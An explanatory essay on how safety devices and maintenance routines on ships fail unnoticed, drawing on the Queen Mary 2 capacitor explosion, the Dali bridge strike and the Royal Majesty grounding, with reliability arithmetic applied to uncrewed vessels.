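A proof test finds faults only in the parts of a system that it exercises. For a float switch that warns of water in the engine room, pressing the test button on the panel checks the horn and the lamp. Lifting the float by hand also checks the switch and the cable. Only pouring water into the bilge shows that water can reach the float, and few engineers want to do that just for a test.

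Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, list several reasons why operators avoid full tests. The tests take time and money, and often require stopping production. Some devices work only once. A realistic test of a fire or gas detector needs fire or gas, which may be more dangerous than leaving the detector untested. Operators sometimes simulate the sensor's signal electronically instead, but this doesn't cover every failure.

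Their worked example involves oxygen sensors, with three partial tests a year (a visual inspection and some electronic checks) and one full test. Over 96 sensor-years, the partial tests found 16 failures and the full tests found 35. From these counts they estimated that a partial test can detect only 42 percent of failures. The partial tests were still well worth doing, because they reduced the average chance of failure from 1.03 to 0.21 percent for an installation that needed any two of its six sensors to work.

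The faults that a test cannot find pile up. If a yearly test covers a fraction c of hidden failures, and the rest wait until an overhaul after T₀ years, the average is roughly

PFD ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₀/2

With λ = 0.02, a coverage of 90 percent and no overhaul in a 20-year life, this comes to about 3 percent, three times the figure for a perfect yearly test. Testing every month instead of every year would lower it only to about 2 percent, because the test never finds the other 10 percent of faults, so past a certain point improving the test's coverage helps more than testing more often.

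### Devices that fail to a safe state

Designers can sometimes build protective devices so that the most likely faults trigger the protective action. Lundteigen gives the example of a relay, an electrically operated switch. If the relay needs current to trigger a shutdown, a power cut disables it and nobody notices. Designers can instead make the relay need current to prevent the shutdown, so that a power cut triggers it at once. Sensor wiring can follow the same idea. Many sensors signal their lowest reading with 4 milliamperes (mA) and their highest with 20 mA, so a current of zero can only mean a fault.

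This approach, fail-safe design, deals well with lost power and broken wires, but not with a valve that has rusted open or a sensor stuck at a believable value. It also can't help with standby units such as a backup pump, which has to start when needed, because no fault in the pump would leave it running.

The larger difficulty at sea is deciding which state is safe. In a factory, it is usually safe to stop everything. A ship that stops in a busy strait because of a loose wire may be in more danger than one that keeps going with a faulty shutdown device. Lundteigen points out that nobody can classify a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing what the device is for. On a crewed ship, an engineer can find the loose wire and restart the engine within minutes. With nobody aboard, the engine stays off until someone ashore can establish that the shutdown was false and override it.

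### Devices that check themselves

Many modern devices continuously test their own electronics and report faults as soon as they find them. In the usual calculation, these faults hardly matter. Lundteigen gives the example of a sensor that is tested yearly and has one hidden failure and three self-detected failures per million hours. If someone repairs each detected fault within eight hours, these faults add only 0.002 percentage points to the average probability that the sensor is not working, which is 0.44 percent.

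The eight-hour figure applies only if a technician is close at hand. Brissaud and Oliveira likewise assume that the resources for a repair are always available. On a ship with nobody aboard, a fault that appears at a random moment during a 14-day crossing goes unrepaired for a week on average, and the same three failures per million hours then add 0.05 percentage points. If the spare part takes three months to arrive, they add 0.66 percentage points, more than all the hidden faults combined. Lundteigen makes the same point about equipment on the seabed, which may take weeks or months to retrieve.

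A known fault is better than a hidden one because the shore staff can act on it. But self-diagnosis checks only the parts that the designer connected to it. A pressure sensor's electronics can pass every check while dirt blocks the pipe leading to the sensor.

### The explosion on *Queen Mary 2*

A protective device can stay broken for a long time even on a ship with engineers, as happened on the cruise liner *Queen Mary 2*. Part of her electrical system exploded on 23 September 2010 as she approached Barcelona with 3,823 people aboard. The account below comes from the *Report on the investigation of the catastrophic failure of a capacitor* (2011) by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

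Four electric motors drove the ship. The equipment that varied their speed also distorted the voltage on board, so the ship had two harmonic filters, one forward and one aft, to absorb the distortion. Each filter contained 27 capacitors in two sections. Each capacitor was an oil-filled steel can nearly a metre tall, containing 36 small elements wired as four groups of nine.

If one element in these capacitors failed, it short-circuited its whole group, and the voltage across each of the other three groups rose by a third, which made another failure more likely. Sparks inside the can would turn the oil into gas, and the can had no fuse, pressure sensor or relief valve.

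The only protection was an imbalance detector on each section. It monitored the current between the section's two halves, which is almost zero as long as all the capacitors match. A small transformer picked up this current and passed it to a relay with a display. The relay raised an alarm at 400 mA and disconnected the filter at 800 mA. One short-circuited group would produce about 1,300 mA, so a working detector should have disconnected the filter long before a can burst.

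In one section of the aft filter, both windings of the transformer that fed the relay had broken. No current reached the relay, regardless of the capacitors' condition, and the display read 000.

At 4:25 in the morning, a capacitor in that section burst at its bottom seam and broke off its mountings. The escaping vapour caught fire, and an electric arc probably jumped between the 11,000-volt conductors nearby. The blast blew a steel door off its hinges 20 metres away, but nobody was hurt. The filter's circuit breaker opened within half a second, but the disturbance had already spread. The propulsion motors lost power almost at once, and about 16 seconds later all the generators shut down. The emergency generator restored the lights. The ship drifted in open water, 36 nautical miles from Barcelona, until it got under way again just before 5:30 on two of its four motors.

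MAIB could not establish what damaged the capacitors, though it thought high voltages or frequent switching were likely causes. It concluded that the detector could have prevented the explosion if it had been working.

### When someone could have found the dead detector

*Queen Mary 2* entered service in January 2004. MAIB found no record that anyone had tested the imbalance alarms or trips at commissioning or at any time afterwards. It could not date the transformer's failure, or even confirm that this detector had ever worked in service, so the earliest of these occasions may have come before the fault:

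- **The factory tests, July 2002.** Engineers checked the alarm and trip settings by feeding a current directly into the relay. This bypassed the transformer, so the test would have given the same result with a broken one. A representative of Lloyd's Register, the ship's classification society, was present.
- **The yearly check.** The filter's manual told the crew to "check the protections" every 12 months. It did not explain how, and MAIB found no record that they did.
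- **The class survey, November 2006.** This was a visual examination and did not include the alarms or trips. The survey also credited the capacitors with passing a test of their insulating fluid. Nobody could have done that test, because the cans were sealed and drawing off fluid would have damaged them.
- **The replacement of capacitors.** Five capacitors in this section needed replacing over the years. Routine checks in dry dock, not alarms, led to four of the replacements. Some of those capacitors had mechanical damage that might not have set off an alarm, so this was a hint and no more.
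- **The dry dock, October 2008.** Converteam, which had supplied the filters, measured every capacitor and found two bad ones, at 36.8 and 36.9 microfarads. A good one measured 27.2, and losing one group raises that by a third, to about 36. Either capacitor should have set off the alarm, and neither had.
- **Any day at all.** The display read 000 in full view. Healthy capacitors are never perfectly matched, and the two sections of the forward filter later showed 65 and 120 mA. Staff at Vishay, which made the detector, thought a reading of zero extremely unlikely in normal service, but the manual did not mention this.

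The October 2008 check was the best chance to catch the problem. Converteam's report to the owner recorded the two bad capacitors and noted that the detection system had not been tested. Together, these entries showed that the ship's only defence against a bursting capacitor was probably not working. But they were in a summary of many dry-dock jobs, and the ship sailed for almost two more years because none of the owner's technical managers, the ship's engineers or Converteam asked why there had been no alarm.

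An ordinary test might not have revealed the fault. In January 2011, with MAIB's inspectors watching, Converteam fed a current into the failed detector's relay. The relay worked, raising the alarm at 400 mA and tripping at 800 mA. The engineers found the fault only when they checked the transformer's windings. Nobody had checked the transformer before, though MAIB's two accounts differ on whether the system had been tested at all. *RMS Queen Mary 2*, MAIB's flyer for the industry, describes routine tests by this same method, whereas the full report found no evidence of any test during the ship's service.

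The other filter also had a hidden fault. In December 2010, less than three months after the explosion, an alarm went off in the forward filter, and the crew read an imbalance of 1,250 mA. The filter should have disconnected itself at 800 mA, but a wiring fault in the protection system prevented it. A class survey in July had passed over this filter's alarms and trips. The crew stopped the motors, disconnected the filter by hand and replaced a bad capacitor.

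The fault may have helped the ship in this case, because the aft filter was still out of action and a trip would have left her with no filter as she approached a port. MAIB thought another blackout could have followed. The trip protected the filter, but its designers had not considered how losing both filters would affect the ship.

Of the four detectors aboard, one was dead and another could raise an alarm but not trip. Finding a dead one is unsurprising, because at the illustrative rate of 0.02 failures per device per year, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one of four untested devices is dead after six and three-quarter years.

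### What changes with no crew

Designers of an uncrewed ship will probably add protective devices, because there is more redundant machinery to switch over and nobody aboard to notice trouble. Each new device can itself have hidden faults, and the ship no longer has a crew who might stumble on them. On *Queen Mary 2*, the crew found some bad capacitors because a can had bulged or leaked, and after an alarm the electrical officer would go into the filter room to look around and smell for oil. His visits were a useful check on the detector, but they were dangerous. MAIB thought it lucky that nobody was in the room when a capacitor burst, and an uncrewed ship removes that risk to people.

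Automatic self-tests could make up for the loss. Software can start a standby pump every month, check the pressure it produces and record the result, even in busy weeks. It can also compare two sensors that should agree. It could have caught the fault on *Queen Mary 2* with a single rule that raises an alarm if the filter is running and the imbalance is exactly zero.

How much this helps depends on the share of hidden faults that the self-test can find. Suppose that a crewed ship has 50 protective devices and nobody tests them, but a crew member happens to discover each dead one after two years on average. An uncrewed ship has 100 devices and no such discoveries. With λ = 0.02 and prompt repair of every fault that comes to light, the expected number of dead devices after seven years is:

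| Ship | Dead devices after seven years |
|---|---|
| Crewed, chance discoveries only | 1.9 of 50 |
| Uncrewed, no tests | 13 of 100 |
| Uncrewed, monthly self-test that can find half of all faults | 6.8 of 100 |
| Uncrewed, monthly self-test that can find 90 percent | 1.5 of 100 |

The device counts and the two-year delay are invented, so only the pattern matters. A thorough self-test can do better than a crew that relies on luck, but a shallow one leaves the ship much worse off and may also do harm by making people confident. If software had fed a current into the relay on *Queen Mary 2* every night, it would have recorded a pass each time, including on the night of the explosion.

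Self-tests find the most faults when they operate the whole chain, from the sensor to the pump or valve. Some of these tests are easy to automate, but others, such as blowing smoke into a smoke detector, need either a technician in port or extra equipment, which can also fail.

### Whether frequent testing does harm

Some engineers object that tests cause failures as well as find them. The objection comes largely from the nuclear industry, where operators complained that they had to test too much and too often. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992), written for the American nuclear regulator, compares the risk that a test removes by finding failures with the risk that it adds by setting off an unplanned shutdown of the plant or wearing out the equipment. An emergency diesel generator, one of the paper's examples,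 ages slowly even when idle, but every test start puts extra stress on it.

Testing also takes a device out of service while the test lasts. Lundteigen (2007) counts this time towards the device's unavailability, as she does the time it spends broken. If each test disables the device for two hours, its average unavailability is roughly λT/2 + d/T, where d is the two hours expressed in years. With λ = 0.02 this gives:

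| Test interval | Dead, unknown to anyone | Disabled for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02% | 1.19% | 1.21% |
| 1 month | 0.08% | 0.27% | 0.36% |
| 1 year | 0.99% | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 5 years | 4.84% | under 0.01% | 4.84% |

The best interval is √(2d/λ), or about 55 days. Weekly testing is slightly worse than yearly testing, so the objection has some force.

A test can itself disable the device. Suppose this happens in one test in a hundred, for example because a technician forgets to reopen a valve, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds about one percentage point to every row, because less frequent testing causes fewer mistakes but leaves each one undetected for longer. Monthly tests then give about 1.4 percent, yearly tests 2 percent and five-yearly tests nearly 6 percent. The mistakes remove much of the advantage of monthly over yearly testing, but both are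 still far better than testing every five years.

Wear from testing is a reason not to test every week, but it does not justify doing no tests at all, as happened on *Queen Mary 2*. Wear also matters for automatic self-tests, which are so easy to run that a designer may schedule far too many. Checking a signal or comparing two sensors causes no wear and can be done continuously, but starting a diesel generator does cause wear, and monthly starts add up to 240 over 20 years.

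The timing of a test matters as well as its frequency. If a standby generator fails its test in port, a technician can repair it before the ship leaves, whereas in mid-ocean the shore staff can do little about it. A full test before each departure also limits the time in which hidden faults can develop to the length of the voyage. On a 14-day crossing, with λ = 0.02 and a test that misses nothing, the average chance that the device is dead is 0.04 percent.

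## How maintenance routines slip over years

Tests meant to be done before every departure usually lapse gradually, and seldom because an owner decides to drop them. A port call runs short, and the technician leaves the standby generator until next time. The generator would have passed anyway, so nothing happens. The next time the schedule is tight, the test is easier to skip because skipping it did no harm before. After two years, the port team tests the generator only at every third or fourth call, newcomers learn that as the routine, and the person who knew why it was tested before every departure has changed jobs.

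A rule that looks careful can have the same result. Suppose an owner checks a device every six months and lengthens the interval by half whenever two checks in a row find nothing. If the device develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, the chance that the checks find nothing in the first eight years is 44 percent. By then the interval has grown from 6 months to 30, and by the test-interval formula, the average chance that the device is not working has risen from 2.5 to about 12 percent. The owner could justify every extension with clean results, even though the device had not become more reliable.

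### Three theories of drift

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the most general account of how routines slip in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as a point moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary. People feel financial pressure and fatigue every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

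Rasmussen thought layered protection makes the limit of safe operation harder to see. If a ship has several safeguards against the same accident, neglecting one has no visible effect. How close an engineer is to an accident then depends on what other people have neglected, which the engineer usually doesn't know. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because the same pressures would erode them. He preferred to make the limit visible and teach people to recognise it.

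The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the original design did not allow for hot gas to damage them, but on early flights it did. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers examined the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but found that people mostly followed them and documented their reasoning.

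In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, uses the term "practical drift" for the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. The book is about two American fighters that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. By then the operation had been running for three years, and each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone after they had entered it. These changes did no harm while the units had little to do with one another. On the day of the shootdown, the units suddenly depended on one another, and each assumed that the others were following the original rules.

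The theories overlap but suggest different places to look. On an autonomous ship, Rasmussen's theory suggests examining the maintenance budget and the length of port calls. Vaughan's suggests rereading decisions to accept a high vibration reading, to see what people compared it with. Snook's applies when several firms share a ship's upkeep. The remote operations centre may believe that the port team tests the alarms, while the port team believes that the equipment maker does it remotely. The alarms can then go untested even if neither team is short of money or has ignored a warning.

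Critics object that drift is much easier to see in hindsight. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 as *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, people who knew how an episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not know, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who reads ten years of deferred jobs after an accident also knows the ending. Vaughan tried to avoid the problem by reconstructing each decision from what the engineers knew at the time, but she and Snook both chose cases that ended in disaster, so their books cannot show how many organisations let their routines slip in the same way without an accident.

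In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Erik Hollnagel argues that the small adjustments blamed for accidents also make ordinary work succeed. If so, finding that such adjustments preceded an accident does little to explain it. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Diane Vaughan's emphasis on culture in explaining the Challenger disaster plays down power, since managers had overridden engineers who argued against the launch.

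An owner can avoid some of the hindsight problem by comparing the maintenance intervals in the written schedule with those in the job records before anything goes wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether a longer interval is dangerous, though, and owners are tempted to conclude that it's safe because nothing has happened yet.

### What a quiet period is worth

Suppose a check guards against a fault that arises once in ten years on average and is obvious as soon as it does. If the owner drops the check, the chance of two years without the fault is

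e^(−2/10) = 0.82

So the owner will see two quiet years 82 percent of the time if the check is essential, and every time if it is useless because the fault never arises. Two quiet years are therefore only weak evidence that the check is useless. A superintendent who began with an even chance that the check was essential should still put it at 45 percent.

Quiet is weaker evidence still when the fault is hidden. Suppose the dropped check was a proof test of an alarm that fails once in ten years, and that the emergency it guards against also comes once in ten years. Trouble now needs both events, in that order:

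| Years without the check | Chance of quiet if the fault shows at once | Chance of quiet if the fault stays hidden until an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 91% |
| 10 | 37% | 74% |
| 30 | 5% | 20% |

After ten quiet years without the alarm test, the superintendent should have lowered their estimate only from 50 to 42 percent. Few ships serve much more than thirty years, so one ship can't provide enough experience to settle the question.

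A fleet of similar ships can provide some evidence that a fault is rare. Fifteen ships accumulate thirty ship-years in two years, and if a visible fault arises on average once every ten years per ship, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of them has it in that time. But dropping the check on all fifteen is risky, because an owner who is wrong about the fault being rare should expect three faults over those two years. It is safer to keep doing the checks and count what they find. Thirty ship-years of checks without a finding are just as informative about visible faults, and far more informative about hidden ones because somebody has looked for them.

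### A destroyer that missed its dry dock

The US Navy's self-defence test ship, which people can operate remotely, has an unusually well-documented maintenance history. The ship is the former destroyer *Paul F. Foster*, 172 metres long and commissioned in 1976. Since 2006 the Navy has used it to test the systems that protect ships from incoming missiles. Nobody is aboard during the tests, because the weapons come too close for a crewed ship to take part safely. At other times it has a crew of civilians and contractors, so its maintenance record is mostly that of a crewed ship. The crew numbered 50 to 60 during the latest overhaul and sailed the ship home afterwards, according to *Self Defense Test Ship Returns Home to Naval Surface Warfare Center* (Rodriguez, 2025).

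The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, inspected the ship in November 2024. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found decayed steel and aluminium throughout the hull structure. Some of the metal was too decayed to weld, so repair teams had covered it with composite patches. Several fuel and water tanks had holes in their tops, and a worker cleaning one tank with low-pressure water had blown a hole in it.

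The ship was last in dry dock in 2012, and it left with known defects unrepaired. In 2017 Navy inspectors reported that it was operating with critical safety issues. Between 2018 and 2022 the Navy decided against a maintenance period because several programmes that needed the ship for tests were already late. The Navy sought a dry docking in fiscal year 2022 but did not get the money. It considered one again for 2024, but its technical staff recommended doing the work alongside a quay.

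The resulting overhaul lasted 14 months, from April 2024 to June 2025, while the ship stayed afloat. Workers repaired fuel tanks, firefighting equipment, seawater valves and engine mounts, and installed new radar and combat systems. They could not do some jobs because opening the hull in the water risked letting the sea in. The Navy does not plan to dry-dock the ship again, and its maintenance officials told GAO that it would be difficult to keep the ship working effectively to the end of the decade.

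This is close to what Rasmussen described. Every postponement had a reason, and test schedules and budgets usually took priority over maintenance. Inspectors did notice the problems and reported them, and the Navy tried to get the ship into dry dock. An autonomous ship with excellent sensors could decay in the same way if nobody had the money or time to act on the readings.

In March 2020, eight years after the last dry docking, contractors used a robot to measure the thickness of the ship's underwater hull. Lawrence (2020), in *Self Defense Test Ship Gets its First-Ever Hull Assessment*, reports that 468,000 readings revealed only a few small spots of minor corrosion, and that the inspection manager credited the crew with very good maintenance inside the ship. The survey gave some reason to think the next dry docking could wait, but it covered the outer plating, and the worst damage GAO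 later described was to tanks and structure inside. GAO also blames much of the ship's condition on its age, so nobody can tell how much of the decay a dry docking in 2022 would have prevented.

The ship's age makes it harder to catch up on postponed maintenance. It is the last of its class in operation, and spare parts are scarce. Its propeller shafts are the only ones of their kind. They passed an inspection shortly before the overhaul, but if one broke beyond repair, the Navy would have no immediate replacement, only an option to order new ones.

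Operators have repeatedly lost partial control of the ship because of communication errors between the remote control console and the steering. The remote control system is due for an upgrade, and the Navy says it has procedures for regaining control before the ship is in danger.

The Navy has not decided how to replace its test ship. It studied replacements between 2013 and 2023, but in October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy ordered the five destroyers it had identified as candidates to stay in service longer. Acquisition officials have no formal requirement for a test ship after fiscal year 2029, while test officials expect to need one well into the 2030s. GAO recommended that the Navy decide how it will maintain this kind of testing. The Navy partially agreed, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

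### The wire and the pump on *Dali*

The container ship *Dali* lost electrical power twice while leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six highway workers. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes two maintenance problems that had lasted for months or years, only one of which looks like drift.

A loose wire caused the Dali's first blackout. According to NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), someone at the shipyard had pushed a label too far along the wire while building the ship. The label made the wire's tip too thick to fit fully into its connector, so the tip only rested against the metal. When it lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut low-voltage power to the steering pumps, the lights and the main engine's cooling pumps.

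The ship's operator, Synergy, required switchboard inspections every 6 months and every 30 months. The crew completed the 6-month inspection on 23 March, three days before the accident, and reported nothing abnormal. Their instructions were to look for loose screws and nuts and to check the condition of certain terminals. The instructions did not explain how to check a terminal or cover all the small control wires. The shipbuilder, Hyundai, also recommended periodic checks of connections without explaining how to do them.

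More inspections of the same kind might not have helped. The ship had thousands of these connections, checking them by hand meant switching off equipment, and repeated handling could itself loosen or damage the wires. The NTSB concluded that an infrared camera might have found the fault, because a poor connection runs hotter than a good one. Hyundai held the owner and operator responsible, saying in a statement quoted by gCaptain that they were obliged to carry out regular and appropriate inspections. Whoever is right, the routine had not decayed; the wire was badly fitted from the start, and the written inspection was never likely to find it.

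The fuel pump is a better example of drift. *Dali* had four diesel generators, and the two running that night were meant to get their fuel from supply and booster pumps that restarted automatically after a blackout. The crew was instead using the flushing pump, which was meant for clearing fuel out of the pipes during maintenance, according to the NTSB's synopsis of the report. The flushing pump had no backup, and after a blackout somebody had to go down two decks with a flashlight to restart it.

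The arrangement had lasted for at least seven months. The previous chief engineer found it in place when he joined in September 2023 and kept it, as did his successor in January 2024. The previous chief engineer said the proper pumps had been out of use for some time, and he feared that bacteria had grown in the old fuel in their pipes and could contaminate the rest of the system. He said he didn't have the few days needed to clean everything. None of the engineers aboard in March 2024 had served on *Dali* before their current contract. Crews learned how the machinery was set up from handover notes, maintenance records and old emails, so each new team could take the shortcut to be the normal way to run the ship.

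Synergy had several chances to find out that the crew was using a flushing pump instead of the proper fuel pumps. Its managers contacted the ship at least daily and could watch machinery data live from shore. They also inspected the ship twice a year, usually for a week or more. The inspection reports from August 2023 and February 2024 included photographs of the flushing pump, and the August photographs showed its gauges registering pressure. In January 2024 the chief engineer wrote in an email, copied to the ship's technical manager, that the proper pumps were not in use. The technical manager later told the NTSB that he had not known about the arrangement. The inspection list covered the supply and booster pumps but not the flushing pump, and while the power stayed on, the live data would presumably have shown normal fuel pressure.

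The day before the accident, while *Dali* lay in port, a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake and stalled the only running generator. A standby generator took over and ran for about five minutes, then slowed for lack of fuel because nobody had yet restarted the flushing pump. The ship lost power again. This second blackout exposed the weakness of relying on that pump for fuel, but *Dali* sailed that night with the same pump feeding both generators.

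At 1:25 the next morning, the loose wire caused the first blackout under way. The crew restored power in 58 seconds, but the flushing pump stayed off, and about a minute later the generators ran short of fuel and the power failed again. The ship hit the bridge two minutes after that. NTSB thinks using the proper pumps would probably have prevented the second blackout, but it does not conclude that this would have saved the bridge. The main engine had stopped eight seconds into the first blackout, when its cooling water pressure fell, and it never restarted.

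An indictment in May 2026 alleges that *Dali* could have passed safely under the bridge with the proper pump, according to CBS News' *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship*. It also accuses Synergy and one of its employees of hiding the use of the flushing pump and falsifying safety inspections, and alleges that the company used the wrong pump on three other ships. The companies called the allegations "unfounded and strenuously denied" in a court filing, according to CBS News' *Judge denies request to delay civil trial for owner, operator of ship*. Synergy pleaded not guilty in July to a revised indictment, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026), and the trial is due to begin in October 2027. Schuler's *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (2026) reports that the ship's chief engineer admitted criminal conduct in an agreement with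 prosecutors.

The lesson for other owners depends on the outcome. If the shortcut spread through handovers and nobody ashore understood it, clearer procedures and better inspection lists might have stopped it. If managers knew and falsified records, Perrow's objection applies, because they could have falsified any additional paperwork too. Owners would then need checks by people who don't report to those managers.

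### When neglect reaches every layer

Several layers of protection can be out of action together because of a common-cause failure or because of neglect, which can disable them without a single shared fault. An owner who is behind on alarm tests is probably behind on sensor calibration too, and a crew that switches off one alarm may ignore others.

Suppose that each ship in a fleet has three layers of protection against flooding: an automatic alarm, a watch kept from shore and an inspection in port. On nine ships in ten, which are well run, each layer is out of action 2 percent of the time. On the remaining ship, which is neglected, each is out of action 50 percent of the time. Across the fleet, the average for each layer is

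0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent

An analyst who sees only this average, and assumes that the layers fail independently, would multiply it by itself twice and expect all three to be down together 0.031 percent of the time. Keeping the two kinds of ship separate gives a different answer:

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.50³ = 0.0125, or 1.25 percent

That is about forty times as often, and the neglected ships account for more than 99.9 percent of it. The error grows with the number of layers:

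| Layers | Expected from fleet averages | Actual share of time all are down | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46% | 2.5% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.031% | 1.25% | 40 |
| 4 | 0.0021% | 0.63% | 290 |

Adding a fourth layer of protection only halves how often a ship loses all protection, because the new layer also goes unmaintained on the neglected ships. A calculation from fleet averages would wrongly predict that such losses become fifteen times rarer. The owner could get nearly the same benefit as a fourth layer by reducing the time each of the three existing layers is out of action on the neglected ships from 50 percent to 40.

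The figures are invented, and real fleets don't divide neatly into good and bad ships. But the *Dali* case suggests that neglect can cluster by operator, since the NTSB found at least one other Synergy ship using its flushing pump in the same way. The clustering could be stronger among autonomous ships. If one office plans the port work, staffs the remote operations centre and schedules the software reviews, a shortage of people or money there weakens all three on every ship it manages.

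Because failures cluster on neglected ships, a dead device is also evidence of wider neglect. If a surveyor tests one layer on a ship picked at random from the example fleet and finds it out of action, the chance that the ship is neglected rises from 10 percent to 74 percent, and the chance that the next layer is also down rises from 6.8 percent to 37 percent. Replacing the dead device alone would not fix the probable neglect, so the surveyor should test the other layers before the ship sails.

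## Navigation and control systems that go wrong while reporting normal

Navigation and control systems can keep running on false information, so the ship steers smoothly, the screen shows it on its planned track and every indicator looks normal. A surveyor can test a float switch by checking whether its alarm sounds, but a test like that would miss this kind of fault. Well-documented cases come from crewed ships whose officers relied on the automation, and from outside shipping, where a missile battery and an airliner had faults that depended on how long the equipment had been switched on.

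### How a controller follows a false reading

An automatic controller compares a sensor's reading with a set value, acts to reduce the difference, and then reads the sensor again. It has no access to the true value. Suppose the sensor has a bias, a constant error b:

reading = true value + b

The controller acts until the reading equals the set value, and at that point

true value = set value − b

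The controller now calculates a difference of zero, whatever the size of b, so a more precise controller would only hold the wrong value more steadily.

A gyrocompass measures the ship's heading, and the autopilot moves the rudder to hold the set heading. If the compass reads 2 degrees too high and the set heading is 090, the ship heads 088. After 100 nautical miles, it is 3.5 miles (100 × sin 2°) off its intended line. An autopilot that also receives the ship's position can steer back to the line. This removes the danger but hides the fault, because the ship then holds a steady 2-degree offset that an officer could easily attribute to a current.

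### The gyrocompass repair on *Tremont*

Correcting a biased sensor while a controller is using it can be more dangerous than leaving it uncorrected. NTSB's *Collision between Containership MSC Rita and Fishing Vessel Tremont* (2023) describes such a case. *Tremont*, a 35-metre trawler, left Massachusetts on 7 October 2022, and its gyrocompass became erratic four or five days later. The captain and the mate judged an error of less than 10 degrees to be tolerable, and they fished for another two weeks.

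Shortly after midnight on 28 October, the mate was alone on watch off Virginia and began adjusting the gyrocompass with the autopilot still engaged. Each adjustment changed the heading reading, and the autopilot moved the rudder to counter the change, as it would in a real turn.

The trawler *Tremont* had been on course to pass behind the container ship *MSC Rita*, but it swung left to a heading of 330 degrees and crossed ahead instead. It then turned right to about 080 degrees and, four minutes later, hit *MSC Rita*'s side. *Tremont* sank before dawn, but all 13 people aboard survived.

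The last turn was 110 degrees, more than ten times the error the mate was trying to correct. He didn't see the 325-metre ship until seconds before the collision because he was busy with the compass. The trawler's receiver for other ships' identification signals had also stopped working properly earlier in the trip, and the crew carried on without it. The NTSB blamed the mate's poor lookout and his decision to leave the autopilot engaged. Investigators never found out what was wrong with the compass.

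On an uncrewed ship, a technician ashore could cause the same accident by recalibrating a sensor or updating its software while a controller is using it. Designers can prevent this by making the software reject any calibration until the ship is steering by another sensor.

### How *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found, probably correctly, that it was in perfect order. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver first lost its satellite signal 52 minutes after departure. The signal returned briefly at about 1:10 p.m., then disappeared for the rest of the voyage.

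The antenna cable had come out of its connector. The cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. The owner had moved the antenna four months earlier to give it a clearer view of the satellites. The NTSB could not determine what had pulled the cable loose.

Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its designers had intended. It took the last known position and kept adding the distance and direction travelled, using the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. This estimate left out the sideways push of wind and current. The receiver signalled the change in four ways:

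- It chirped like a wristwatch for one second, in the chart room behind the main console.
- It displayed the letters SOL and DR, for "solution" and "dead reckoning", in characters much smaller than the position figures.
- It closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had never connected an alarm to it.
- It marked the position data it was sending to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the mark.

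The missing external alarm was a hidden failure present since the ship was built in 1992. The autopilot did not read the mark because the two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any equipment using the data would check whether it was valid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop sending or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver in dead-reckoning mode. The NTSB thought STN Atlas should still have programmed its autopilot to read the mark, which was part of the standard.

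The autopilot did have a check of its own. It calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning, compared the result with the position from the receiver, and sounded a loud alarm if they were more than 200 metres apart. But the receiver was now using the same speed log and the same gyrocompass. Let x be the true position, s the error that the two estimates share, and e₁ and e₂ the small errors that they don't share. The difference between them is

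(x + s + e₁) − (x + s + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared error cancels out. It grew to 17 nautical miles while the two estimates stayed within 200 metres of each other.

Earlier GPS trouble had usually set off this alarm, because poor reception made the position jump. Officers had therefore learned to expect a loud warning when the GPS was unreliable. This time the position moved smoothly, so the alarm stayed silent.

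### Half a knot for 34 hours

An error of 17 nautical miles over 34 hours is

17 / 34 = 0.5 knots

or half a nautical mile per hour. In a four-hour watch, it adds up to two miles. The passage to Boston normally took 41 hours for 677 miles, an average of 16.5 knots, and at that speed a sideways drift of half a knot turns the ship's path by less than 2 degrees. In the open ocean, nobody would notice this by looking out of the window.

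Ordinary weather could have caused the 17-mile drift. The NTSB estimated that the wind, which averaged 16 knots from the east-northeast, could have driven a surface current of 0.32 knots. Over 34 hours, that current accounts for about 11 miles, and the wind pushing on the ship's high sides could account for much of the rest.

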